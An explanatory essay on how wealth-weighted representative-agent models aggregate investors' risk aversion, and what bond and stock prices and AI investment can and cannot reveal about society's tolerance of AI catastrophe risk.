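# Wealth-Weighted Representative Agents and What Markets Reveal About Tolerance of AI Catastrophe Risk

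## What does it mean to say that a market tolerates a risk?

Economists often describe a financial market as though a single investor had set all its prices. They call this imaginary investor the representative agent, and choose its preferences so that its decisions would produce the same prices that many different people produce by trading with each other. When economists speak of a market's attitude to risk, they mean how cautious the representative agent would have to be to produce the observed prices.

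Economists have recently applied these tools to artificial intelligence, which could greatly speed up economic growth but which some researchers fear could also cause a catastrophe or end human life. If investors buy AI shares and companies invest heavily in AI despite knowing of this danger, the market may appear to accept the risk, but this doesn't show that society does, because wealthier people have more influence on prices. The representative agent may therefore be more or less willing to take risks than a society in which everyone counted equally.

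### Utility and risk aversion

Utility is a number that represents how well off a person is. Economists usually assume that it rises with consumption, but by less for each additional dollar, so an extra $1,000 a year does more for someone who lives on $10,000 than for someone who lives on $100,000. This diminishing marginal utility is enough to make a person dislike risk. Losing $4,000 would lower their utility by more than gaining $4,000 would raise it, so they would turn down a bet with equal chances of each.

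Relative risk aversion, written γ, measures how strongly a person dislikes gambles over a given percentage of their consumption. The usual formula for utility holds γ constant at every level of consumption c, which gives it the name constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = log c when γ = 1.

Suppose someone who consumes $40,000 a year faces a coin toss that will raise or lower that figure by 10 percent, to $44,000 or $36,000. With γ = 1, the toss is about as good as a certain $39,800, so this person would pay about $200 to avoid it. They would pay $400 with γ = 2 and about $1,770 with γ = 10. Risk tolerance is 1/γ, so it is 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in these three cases.

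A rich person can seem bolder than a poorer one even when both have the same relative risk aversion. Suppose γ is 2 for everyone. A person who consumes $400,000 a year would pay only $40 to avoid the same $4,000 coin toss, a tenth of what the person who consumes $40,000 would pay. The richer person has more consumption to absorb the loss, and so has a higher *absolute* risk tolerance, which economists measure in money.

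In this formula, utility has a ceiling only when γ is greater than 1, which matters a great deal for AI. Even infinite consumption would then raise a person's well-being by only a finite amount. If γ is 1 or less, a large enough gain in consumption can outweigh almost any danger.

### From one person to a market, and to a society

The link between the representative agent and actual prices is the stochastic discount factor, M, the value today of one unit of consumption in each possible future state. The price P of an asset with an uncertain future payoff X is

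P = E[M × X], where M = β × (future consumption / present consumption)^(−Γ).

E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures, β is a small discount for waiting, and Γ is market risk aversion, the representative agent's counterpart of γ. Because the exponent is negative, M is large when consumption has fallen. If Γ is 2 and consumption halves, a dollar in that state is worth four times as much to the agent as a dollar when consumption has stayed level. If Γ is 10, it is worth 1,024 times as much. Stocks tend to pay badly in those states, so investors will hold them only if their price is low enough to give a higher average return than safe bonds. This difference in returns is the equity premium, and for a given amount of risk, it increases with Γ.

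A social welfare function combines the well-being of individuals into one ranking of outcomes. The equal-weight version adds up everyone's utility, rich or poor. Each person counts equally, but an extra dollar adds more to the total when it goes to someone poorer. With γ = 2, a dollar for someone who consumes $20,000 adds four times as much as a dollar for someone who consumes $40,000. The market's representative agent instead averages people's risk tolerance in proportion to their wealth, so a person who owns nothing has almost no effect on share prices.

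All of this assumes that somebody is alive to consume. A catastrophe is any very large loss, including extinction, in which nobody survives to consume or collect a payoff. In the formula for M with Γ = 2, a disaster that destroys half of consumption multiplies the value of a payout by four, and one that destroys 90 percent multiplies it by a hundred. If the disaster kills everyone, the value drops to zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that human investors presumably place no value on payouts that would arrive after human extinction. Fear of a disaster with survivors can therefore make a safe bond more attractive, while fear of extinction makes it less attractive.

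### Three meanings of "market-revealed tolerance"

The oldest of them is the risk aversion that economists infer from the equity premium. Perhaps the clearest example of its use is Pindyck and Wang (2009), *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*. They model an economy with one representative consumer, in which random shocks destroy part of the capital stock, and fit the model to American data from 1947 to 2008. The volatility, skewness and kurtosis of stock returns determine the size and frequency of the shocks, and the equity premium then determines the consumer's relative risk aversion. From these they calculate the highest permanent consumption tax that "society" should accept to eliminate shocks that destroy more than about 10 or 15 percent of capital. Applying the stock market's risk aversion to society assumes that one consumer can represent both. The catastrophes in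 the model also leave survivors, who can collect on insurance.

Inferring risk tolerance from market prices requires separating how averse investors are to a risk from how likely they think it is. The equity premium has been roughly 5 to 7 percent a year. A very cautious agent who expects ordinary recessions would demand a premium of that size, but so would a moderately cautious one who expects a rare disaster. Pindyck and Wang address this problem by first using the pattern of returns to estimate how likely and how severe disasters are, so their results are only as reliable as their model of those returns.

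A second usage starts from the prices of bonds and of shares in AI companies. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead soon, have little reason to save, so either expectation should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. In the simplest case, the real rate equals people's impatience plus γ times expected growth. If impatience is 1 percent and γ = 1, the real rate is 2 percent when people expect annual growth of 1 percent, and 31 percent when they expect an AI-driven boom with annual growth of 30 percent. Share prices are harder to interpret because a boom would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, while the prospect of extinction lowers share values.

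However, this work mostly recovers investors' beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025, and found that yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. Assuming a representative agent with γ = 2, they calculate that the average release corresponds to a drop of either about 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth or about 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, which could be extinction or a world of unlimited plenty. By the simple rule above, a γ of 4 would roughly halve the implied change in growth, so bond prices alone cannot show both what investors expect and how much they mind it.

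Finally, some people take the vast sums companies are spending on AI as a sign that those who control the capital find the gamble worthwhile. Here too, the published inference is about expectations. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who conclude from the scale of AI spending by large American technology firms that those firms' plans imply high, and very uncertain, growth. Inferring a willingness to accept a risk of catastrophe requires further assumptions about who decides and what they stand to lose. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say a few political leaders and heads of AI laboratories will probably make the decision to deploy the most powerful systems. They think these people are unusually unafraid of existential risk, and that rivalry between firms or states might force them to deploy anyway. If so, investment would be evidence about a few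 people and the pressures on them, but not much about the average shareholder, let alone the average person.

These usages can lead to opposite conclusions about the same market. For example, a high equity premium suggests a cautious representative agent, while heavy spending on a dangerous technology suggests a reckless one. The claim that "the market" tolerates AI risk is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which usage they mean.

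### Why one number matters so much

A small group of economic models weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction, and the risk their planners accept depends heavily on γ. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) finds that a planner offered 10 percent annual growth at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would run a total risk of about one in three if γ is 1, but only 4 percent if γ is 2. The difference is larger in Growiec and Prettner's model, where a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human flourishing) kills everyone at once and a well-aligned one brings growth of 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts a 45 percent chance of extinction when γ is 1, about 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001 percent when γ is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but their table and formula yield 0.28.) The accepted risk falls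 mainly because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1, which limits how much extra growth can be worth.

Jones concentrates on γ values of 1 and above, as a large literature in macroeconomics does. Growiec and Prettner take a range of 0.7 to 2 from the empirical literature and prefer values above 1. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour striking results. The corrected average is about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The two fields' estimates differ over the range in which the tolerable risk of extinction falls from nearly a half to almost nothing.

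Modellers, meanwhile, often assume a value for γ rather than estimating it. An earlier version of the same study, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports that they most often assume 10, and that many cite a 1985 paper by Mehra and Prescott that proposed 10 as a reasonable upper limit. A planner with a γ of 10 would accept practically no risk of extinction for the sake of growth.

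This may also be the wrong number to use. The estimates come from how people save and invest through ordinary changes in consumption. In the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula, γ governs both how much people dislike gambles and how much they want to even out consumption over time. Models of AI risk also use it to determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner concede that nobody knows whether these three preferences are related, or how to aggregate any of them across people who differ.

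### The suspicion, step by step

If the models depend on γ, and γ comes partly from markets, then it matters whose γ the markets reflect. The suspicion that they reflect the wrong people's runs as follows:

1. Market prices weight people's attitudes to risk by their wealth.
2. Wealthier people are less risk-averse than poorer people.
3. Asset prices, or investment in AI, reveal attitudes to catastrophe.
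4. So markets overstate the risk of AI catastrophe that a society would tolerate if everyone counted equally.

Each link can fail. The wealth weighting holds best when people can trade and insure every risk. In incomplete markets, where they can't, the people who set the price of a safe bond may be quite different from those who stand to gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents an incomplete-markets model by the economist Caleb Maresca, with several types of household instead of one. In it, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, while the single-agent reasoning predicts that it would rise.

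Elminejad and colleagues find that studies of stockholders tend to report substantially lower risk aversion, which gives some support to the claim about the wealthy. But stockholders are not the same group as the rich, and a rich person who puts more dollars at risk than a poor one may have the same γ, as in the $4,000 coin toss.

An investor may hold AI shares because they think catastrophe is unlikely, and that belief is not evidence that they tolerate the risk. If the catastrophe is extinction, they have little reason to trade against it, however much they dread it, because no payoff afterward would have any value to them.

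Even if the three premises were true, the conclusion might not follow, because it assumes that a less wealthy and more cautious public would accept less risk from AI. Poorer people also have more to gain from growth. Jones observes that someone with very low consumption, for whom each extra dollar matters a great deal, would be more willing to risk their life for a much higher standard of living than someone who is already comfortable. An equal-weight social welfare function gives poorer people's preferences far more weight than a market does, so the acceptable risk of extinction could be higher under that function.

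## Why does the market's representative investor weight people by wealth?

People influence share prices by buying and selling, so their influence depends on how much money they invest. Two people with the same attitude to risk will want to keep the same percentage of their wealth in shares, but if one is ten times richer, that person will buy ten times as many. This alone makes the representative agent's preferences lean towards those of the rich, without any assumption that the rich deserve more say.

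### How the weights arise

Suppose there are only two investments, a safe bond with return r and a share in the whole stock market with expected return μ and volatility (standard deviation) σ. An investor with wealth w and relative risk aversion γ chooses how many dollars, x, to put into shares.

The benefit of holding shares is the extra return, which averages x(μ − r) dollars. The cost is the risk. If the risk is small relative to the investor's wealth, the amount they would pay to be rid of it is roughly γx²σ²/(2w). Doubling x doubles the benefit but quadruples the cost, so the investor stops buying at

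x = w(μ − r) / (γσ²).

If the extra return is 6.4 percent and the volatility is 16 percent, an investor with $100,000 and γ = 2 would hold $125,000 of shares and borrow $25,000. With γ = 6, the same investor would hold about $42,000 of shares and lend out the rest. An investor with $1 million and γ = 2 would hold $1.25 million of shares.

Prices adjust until people want to hold exactly the shares that exist. Let W be everyone's wealth added together. Each dollar that one person lends is a dollar that somebody else borrows, so loans cancel out in the total and the shares must be worth W. Adding up everyone's demand gives

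(μ − r)/σ² × Σ w_i/γ_i = W,

where Σ means the sum over all investors i. A single investor who owned all of W, with a relative risk aversion of Γ, would choose to hold exactly W of shares only if (μ − r)/σ² = Γ. Putting Γ into the sum and rearranging gives

1/Γ = Σ s_i/γ_i,

where s_i = w_i/W is person i's share of total wealth. The market's risk tolerance is therefore the average of individual risk tolerances, with each person counting in proportion to their wealth. Γ itself is a weighted *harmonic* mean of individual risk aversions, which is the inverse of an average of inverses.

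Bold people, who have a low γ, pull a harmonic mean down even when everyone is equally rich. If two people have the same wealth, and one has a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 33, Γ is only 1.9, although the ordinary average is 17. The bold person buys nearly all the shares, so the cautious person's opinion of them hardly matters. Real people may differ this much. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, cite a survey in which 5 percent of people had a γ of 33 or more and 5 percent had one of 1.3 or less. Both the harmonic mean and the weighting by wealth can therefore make a market look bolder than its average participant.

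### An example population

Suppose that 100 people own $10 million between them. The richest ten own 70 percent of it, or $700,000 each, and have γ = 2. The other ninety own 30 percent, or about $33,000 each, and have γ = 6. Then

1/Γ = 0.7/2 + 0.3/6 = 0.40, so Γ = 2.5.

Replacing the shares of wealth with shares of the population gives

0.1/2 + 0.9/6 = 0.20, and a risk aversion of 5.0.

So this market appears half as risk-averse as it would if the formula weighted everyone equally, and much less risk-averse than 90% of the people in the economy.

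The rich group would hold $8.75 million of shares, $1.75 million more than its wealth, and would borrow the difference from the other ninety people. Longstaff and Wang describe credit this way in *Asset Pricing and the Credit Market*, with less risk-averse people borrowing to take on more of the risk. Here the rich group bears 87.5 percent of the market's risk and everyone else bears 12.5 percent. An ordinary average of γ with these weights, 0.875 × 2 + 0.125 × 6, is also 2.5. Γ is therefore people's average risk aversion, weighted by how much of the market's risk they bear.

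Γ would be 5.0 if all 100 people had the same wealth and each kept their own γ. This number does not come from an equal-weight social welfare function, which adds up people's utilities rather than their risk tolerances.

### When the weights make no difference

The gap between the two averages has a simple form. If there are N people and their average wealth is w̄, then

1/Γ − (1/N) Σ 1/γ_i = Cov(w_i/w̄, 1/γ_i).

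The right-hand side is the covariance, across people, between relative wealth and risk tolerance. It is positive if richer people tend to be more tolerant of risk, and negative if they tend to be less so. In the example, each rich person has 7 times the average wealth and a tolerance of 0.5, while each of the others has a third of the average wealth and a tolerance of 0.167. Average tolerance is 0.2. The covariance is

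0.1 × (7 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.2) + 0.9 × (0.333 − 1) × (0.167 − 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20,

which is exactly the difference between 0.40 and 0.20.

Inequality can't create this gap by itself. If everyone had a γ of 4, Γ would be 4 even if one person owned nearly everything. The gap also disappears when people's risk tolerance varies but is unrelated to their wealth. It would reverse if the ten rich people had a γ of 6 and the other ninety had a γ of 2. Γ would then be 3.75 and the head-count figure about 2.1, so the market would understate the public's tolerance of risk. The claim that markets overstate society's tolerance of risk therefore depends on whether the rich have a lower γ.

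The wealth weights also depend on the assumption that people's relative risk aversion stays the same as they get richer. If their absolute risk aversion stayed the same instead, a billionaire would put no more dollars into shares than a cleaner with the same preferences, and would have no more influence on prices. Few people invest like this. Wealth enters the formula because prices depend on the sum of people's absolute risk tolerances, and the absolute risk tolerance of someone with constant relative risk aversion γ is w/γ.

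### The planner behind the market

The argument so far involves two assets and modest risks. We can reach the same result more generally by first asking what a planner would have to care about to choose the outcome the market produces.

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that such a planner exists for any competitive economy that meets some standard conditions. The planner maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

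α_1u_1(c_1) + α_2u_2(c_2) + … + α_nu_n(c_n),

subject to what the economy can produce. The α's are the Negishi weights, and each is inverse to that person's marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar.

Negishi wanted a new proof that a competitive equilibrium exists, not an ethical theory. His proof shows where the weights come from. For any set of weights, the planner's best allocation comes with a set of prices. At those prices, some people's allotments will cost more than they can afford, while others will have money left over. Negishi then lowers the weights of people who overspend and raises the weights of those who underspend. He uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one set of weights leaves everybody exactly on budget. At those weights, the planner's allocation is also a market equilibrium.

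Suppose two people with log utility share 100 units of food, with one owning 80 and the other 20. A planner who weighted them equally would give them 50 each, but the second person owns too little to buy 50. The planner leaves each person with what they own only if the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. If both have γ = 2, the ratio has to be 16 to 1, because marginal utility now falls faster with consumption and the first person needs a larger relative weight to keep 80 units. The weights therefore depend on who owns what at the start. Negishi assumed that everybody begins with at least a little of every good, which ensures that every weight is positive, but someone who owns almost nothing gets a weight close to zero.

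The planner keeps moving consumption between people until α_i multiplied by marginal utility is the same for everyone. With constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility is c^(−γ), so if everyone has the same γ,

α_i is proportional to c_i^γ.

Someone who consumes 10 times as much as another person gets 10 times the weight under log utility, 100 times if γ is 2, and a million times if γ is 6. These ratios assume that both people have the same γ. If they don't, the ratio of their weights changes with the units used to measure consumption. This planner values an extra dollar equally whoever receives it, which is why the weights have attracted ethical criticism when economists use them to judge policies.

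### How tolerance adds up, and how it differs from Negishi's weights

The planner is also a representative agent. Robert Wilson worked out how to determine its risk aversion in the 1960s while studying syndicates, groups that make a risky decision together and divide the proceeds. Earlier theorists had mostly studied teams whose members share a utility function, whether or not they agree about probabilities. Wilson's *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) describes a special case in which a syndicate acts like one person whose risk attitude and beliefs combine those of its members. His *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968) gives the general theory. Hara and colleagues restate its central result, that the group's absolute risk tolerance is the sum of its members' absolute risk tolerances.

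To prove this, suppose that total consumption, C, rises by one dollar, and person i gets a fraction f_i of it. Let t_i be person i's absolute risk tolerance. By definition, an extra dollar lowers person i's marginal utility by a proportion 1/t_i, so a fraction f_i of a dollar lowers it by f_i/t_i. The planner keeps α_i times marginal utility equal for everyone, so everyone's marginal utility must fall by the same proportion. This means f_i/t_i is the same for everyone. Since the fractions add up to one, that common value is 1/(t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n). The planner's own marginal utility falls by this proportion too, so the planner's absolute risk tolerance is the sum of the t's.

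With constant relative risk aversion, t_i = c_i/γ_i. Dividing the sum by C gives

1/Γ = Σ (c_i/C)/γ_i,

which is the formula from the stock market again, except that the weights are now shares of consumption. The α's have dropped out. They affect Γ only by determining who consumes what.

The two sets of weights are easy to confuse because both are proportional to consumption under log utility, but they differ for any other γ. Suppose everyone has a γ of 2 and one person consumes ten times as much as another. The richer person counts 10 times as much in the average of risk tolerances and 100 times as much in the planner's sum of utilities. Because everyone has the same γ, the weights in the average have no effect on Γ, which is also 2. A market can therefore have the same risk aversion as every member of the public and still correspond to a social welfare function that weights people very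 unequally.

### Wealth shares or consumption shares?

In a single-period model, people consume whatever wealth they end up with, so shares of wealth equal shares of consumption. The two are also equal over many periods if everyone consumes the same fraction of their wealth each year. Otherwise, the relation between asset returns and consumption depends on shares of consumption. *Young, Old, Conservative, and Bold* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2007) uses consumption weights in a model with two types of investor, where the reward for bearing risk equals Γ times the volatility of total consumption.

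The choice of weights can matter a lot, because people who live on their wages may own very little and still consume a fair amount. Suppose the rich tenth in the example accounts for only 25 percent of consumption and everybody can trade freely. Then 1/Γ = 0.25/2 + 0.75/6 = 0.25, so Γ is 4.0 instead of 2.5, much closer to the head-count figure of 5.0. Counting the value of future wages as wealth would move the result in the same direction. Someone who calls the market "wealth-weighted" and means only financial wealth will probably exaggerate how much the rich dominate, at least if everyone takes part in the market.

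Grossman and Shiller (1981), in *Consumption Correlation and Risk Measurement in Economies with Non-Traded Assets*, derived the consumption-weighted formula without a planner. They began with one person who can trade two assets and has chosen the best portfolio, so moving a dollar from one asset to the other can't raise expected utility. Over a short enough interval, this implies that the difference between the assets' expected returns equals the person's relative risk aversion, γ, times the covariance between that difference in returns and the person's consumption growth. Grossman and Shiller multiplied each person's equation by that person's consumption, divided it by that person's γ, and added up the results across the population. This gives the same equation for the whole population, with total consumption in place of individual consumption and the consumption-weighted harmonic mean of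 everyone's γ in place of the individual γ.

They also noted that this number stays constant over time if everyone has the same γ, or if γ differs between people but is uncorrelated with their share of consumption. That is close to the covariance condition above, although strictly, risk tolerance (the inverse of γ) has to be uncorrelated with consumption share.

### One agent for today's prices, or for any prices?

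An economist can validly use today's Γ to predict what would happen if wealth changed hands only under strict conditions. Rubinstein (1974), in *An aggregation theorem for securities markets*, found sufficient conditions for prices not to depend on how wealth is distributed, and Brennan and Kraus (1978), in *Necessary Conditions for Aggregation in Securities Markets*, asked which conditions are necessary. For people with constant relative risk aversion, the main requirement is that they all have the same γ. Redistribution would then leave Γ unchanged, because the people who gain wealth would invest it just as its previous owners did.

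A weaker kind of representative agent is available much more often. Constantinides showed in *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation* (1982) that economists can price assets with a single composite investor even when people's demands don't add up so neatly, provided that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade and insure every risk. But that investor's preferences depend on the existing distribution of wealth. In *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) find the same distinction between weaker and stronger representative agents when two people trade two assets with an automated program. They can construct a representative agent for any particular equilibrium, but one that works for every equilibrium exists, under some regularity conditions, only if both people have the same preferences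 and those preferences don't change with scale.

This matters for AI because a large boom would probably change who owns what. Even a perfect estimate of Γ from today's prices would apply only to today's owners, and different people might be pricing the risks a few years into the boom.

Disagreement about probabilities creates a further problem because, as Hara and colleagues stress, treating the planner's utility function as an ordinary investor's depends on everyone sharing the same beliefs. Wilson tried to identify when a group whose members disagree can still act like one person. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected his main result in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, proving that dividing the proceeds by a linear formula is sufficient for this but not necessary.

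### Why market risk aversion moves

If people differ in γ, Γ will change when share prices move, even if nobody's preferences change. Less risk-averse investors hold more shares relative to their wealth, so price changes affect their wealth more. In the example, the rich group holds $8.75 million of shares and owes $1.75 million. If share prices fall by 40 percent, its wealth drops from $7 million to $3.5 million, while the wealth of the other ninety people drops from $3 million to $2.5 million. The rich group's share of total wealth falls from 70 to 58 percent, which raises Γ from 2.5 to about 2.8.

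Dumas (1986), in *Two-Person Dynamic Equilibrium*, was among the first to analyse this process in detail. He studied two investors, one with log utility and the other with a different γ, who lend to each other and invest in one risky form of production. Wealth moves randomly between them, which changes their expected future returns. The second investor has a reason to hedge against these changes, but the first doesn't, because people with log utility invest as though only the current period mattered. The simple rule for x leaves out this hedging motive.

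Hara and colleagues proved a general version of the result. If no one becomes more risk-averse as they get richer, and people differ in relative risk aversion, then Γ must fall as total consumption rises. The more people differ in their risk tolerance, the faster it falls. An earlier version of the work, *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules* (Hara and Kuzmics, 2004), also shows that the representative agent resembles the least risk-averse people when total consumption is very high, because they consume almost all of it, and the most risk-averse people when it is very low, for the same reason.

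Suppose the two groups in the example population begin with 70 and 30 percent of consumption and have already traded claims on every possible future, including disasters. If the cautious group's consumption falls to a fraction z of its old level, the bold group's falls to z³ of its old level, because its γ is a third as large. A disaster that cuts the cautious group's consumption by 20 percent therefore cuts the bold group's by 49 percent.

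| Total consumption, relative to today | Share going to the group with γ = 2 | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 70% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.1 |

So the market's risk aversion is higher for a catastrophe than for ordinary fluctuations. An economist who estimated Γ at 2.5 in normal times and held it constant would calculate that a dollar would be worth 316 times as much after a 90 percent fall in consumption as it is today. The people in this economy would value it at about 2,000 times as much. A Γ estimated from everyday returns can therefore understate the market's aversion to the risk of disasters with survivors. For a tenfold boom, it errs slightly in the opposite direction.

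Gârleanu and Panageas explain that people with different γs accumulate wealth at different average rates, so in most models where investors live forever, one type eventually owns everything. Dumas found conditions under which both investors in his model keep some of the wealth. Chan and Kogan avoided the problem in 2002 by assuming that people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Gârleanu and Panageas instead assume that people die and that newborns of both types arrive with the same earnings and no financial wealth. This keeps replenishing the wealth of whichever type has fallen behind.

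It is less clear how much of real market behaviour this mechanism explains. Bhamra and Uppal (2010), in *Asset Prices with Heterogeneity in Preferences and Beliefs*, solved a model with two types of investor and found that differences in γ make share prices more volatile. But these differences produced a reward for risk as high as in real markets only if investors were also pessimistic on average.

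The representative agent also doesn't have to resemble any real person. In the simple model, Γ always lies between the lowest and highest γ, but the agent's other traits may fall outside the range found among real people. Tran and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Behavior of Savings and Asset Prices*, call the agent's traits "market-revealed" and find that its motive to save as a precaution can be much stronger than that of the most prudent real person. People in their model face uncertainty about both the economy and their own place in it, and prices respond to both. Even the reward for risk can be higher than it would be if everyone belonged to the more cautious type. This happens in some of Gârleanu and Panageas's examples, where a person's dislike of risk can differ from their dislike of uneven consumption over time.

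### When people cannot trade every risk

The results about planners require complete markets, but real people can't sell their future wages or buy insurance against every kind of disaster. Suppose a catastrophe cut the consumption of everyone in the example by 90 percent, and they had been unable to trade claims on it beforehand. Afterwards, a dollar would be worth 100 times as much as before to someone with γ = 2, and a million times as much to someone with γ = 6. No single stochastic discount factor could describe what both would have paid for protection.

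Grossman and Shiller's formula holds even if people have risky wages and houses that they can't trade, and even if they have different information, so long as each of them can freely trade the asset in question. Bad luck that affects only one person, such as losing a job when the economy is doing well, is unrelated to market returns, so it drops out when one adds up the population. However, Grossman and Shiller assume that consumption changes smoothly, without jumps.

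Constantinides and Duffie (1996), in *Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers*, showed that when people suffer large, lasting losses of income that they can't insure, and the spread of those losses varies over time, asset prices depend on how unequally people's consumption is changing as well as on its average growth. Suppose that everybody has γ = 2 and that a recession reduces total consumption by 10 percent. If everyone loses 10 percent, an extra dollar in the recession is worth 1.23 times as much as in normal times. If a fifth of the population loses half its consumption and the rest lose nothing, and nobody knows beforehand who will be affected, an extra dollar is worth 1.6 times as much on average. An economist who looked only at total consumption would need a Γ of about 4.5 to explain this, which is higher than anyone's actual γ because people couldn't insure against the losses.

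Limits on borrowing can distort Γ even more. In the example, the rich group needs to borrow $1.75 million to hold all the shares it wants. If nobody can borrow, it can buy only $7 million of shares, and the other ninety people must put all their wealth into the remaining $3 million. Their γ is 6, so they will do this only if the extra return on shares is 6σ². The market now appears to have a Γ of 6, although people with a γ of 2 still own 70 percent of the wealth. These people would like to buy more shares but can't, so a small change in their attitude to risk would not affect prices.

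Some people don't own shares. If the ninety cautious people lend all their money to the rich group, the sum no longer includes their risk tolerance, so 1/Γ = 0.7/2 = 0.35 and Γ is about 2.9. This is higher than the 2.5 that results when everyone owns shares, even though only the bold people still own them, because ten people now bear all the risk that a hundred used to share. An economist would therefore infer a value of about 2.9 from the extra return on shares, which is neither the shareholders' own γ of 2 nor an average for the population.

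People who own no traded assets have no direct weight in this calculation, so their fear of a catastrophe does not affect share prices through a portfolio. If the γ of the ninety people who stay out of the stock market rose from 6 to 60, the extra return on shares in this example would not change. People without traded assets can still affect prices indirectly, through their work, purchases and votes.

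## Are wealthier people less risk-averse?

Wealth weighting lowers the market's risk aversion below the public's only if richer people tend to have a lower γ. Wealth in the United States is so concentrated that even a weak relation between wealth and γ could matter. Economists have looked for this relation in surveys, tax records and the portfolios of billionaires, and their results conflict.

### Who owns American companies

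The main official source on ownership is the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, which combine a household survey every three years with quarterly totals for the whole economy. In the first quarter of 2026, these accounts show that the poorer half of households by wealth held 1.1 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds. The next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, down from 21.2 percent in 2002, which leaves about 87 percent for the richest tenth. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports 88 percent, not counting retirement accounts. According to the Federal Reserve, households between the 90th and 99th percentiles held $24.0 trillion in the second quarter, nearly twice as much as four years earlier.

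Some articles give a higher figure. Axios' *The rich now own a record share of stocks* (January 2024) reported that the top tenth held 93 percent of stock market wealth. Two months later, the Federal Reserve corrected an error in how it had distributed shares and several other assets among households. Its current series imply less than 88 percent for late 2023, so the error may explain much of the difference.

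Total wealth is less concentrated than stock ownership. Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* that the top 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of U.S. household wealth and the bottom half hold 2.3 percent.

The Federal Reserve's figures for corporate shares include private corporations as well as listed ones, but not unincorporated businesses, which are also concentrated at the top. Voronoi's *Top 1% of U.S. Households Own 53% of Private Business Assets* gives the next 9 percent of households 31.6 percent of these assets in 2024 and the bottom half 1.1 percent. (Its text attributes the 53 percent to the top 0.1 percent, but the shares add up to 100 only if the group is the top 1 percent.)

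Axios reports that 42 percent of households owned no shares in the 2022 survey, even though the 58 percent that owned some, either directly or through funds, was a record. Far fewer households pick their own shares. In the 2025 survey, 19.0 percent of families owned shares directly, with a typical holding of $30,000 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

These figures are an imperfect measure of risk tolerance, because a family whose only wealth is a house may own no shares for reasons unrelated to its attitude to risk. The bottom half has about 2 percent of the wealth but only 1 percent of the shares, so the percentage of its wealth held in shares is about half that of households overall. Under the simple portfolio rule, in which that percentage is inversely proportional to γ, this would imply that these households are about twice as risk-averse as the market.

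### What surveys and portfolios show

Almost everyone agrees that richer people have lower *absolute* risk aversion. The suspicion about markets requires them to have lower *relative* risk aversion too.

Guiso and Paiella (2008), in *Risk Aversion, Wealth, and Background Risk*, tested both with a Bank of Italy survey that asked people how much they would pay for a security with an even chance of gaining them 10 million lire (about €5,000) or losing them whatever they had paid. The less someone would pay, the more risk-averse they were. Absolute risk aversion fell as consumption rose, but with an elasticity of only about 0.7. Someone who consumed twice as much was about 38 percent less averse to the same gamble, whereas a constant γ would make them 50 percent less averse. The richer person's *relative* risk aversion was therefore about 23 percent higher, not lower as suspected. Risk aversion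 also varied enormously between people, and their wealth and other characteristics explained little of the variation.

Answers to a hypothetical question about €5,000 may be a poor guide to how people invest their savings. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2008), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, followed American households in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey. If people become less risk-averse as they get richer, they should move a larger percentage of their liquid wealth into shares when that wealth rises. Brunnermeier and Nagel found almost no such effect. Chiappori and Paiella (2011), in *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant*, reached the same result with Italian households, even among families whose incomes had changed a great deal.

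One weakness of this evidence is inertia, which Brunnermeier and Nagel found to be strong. Someone who inherits cash and leaves it in the bank will have a smaller percentage of their wealth in shares, even if the money has made them more willing to take risks.

Another limitation of the panel studies is that they compare each household with itself over time, so they test whether people become more risk-tolerant as they get richer. The covariance condition, which is what matters for Γ, is about whether people who are rich today are more risk-tolerant than people who are poor today. If some people are risk-tolerant from youth and end up rich, wealth and risk tolerance will be correlated even if a change in wealth never changes anyone's γ.

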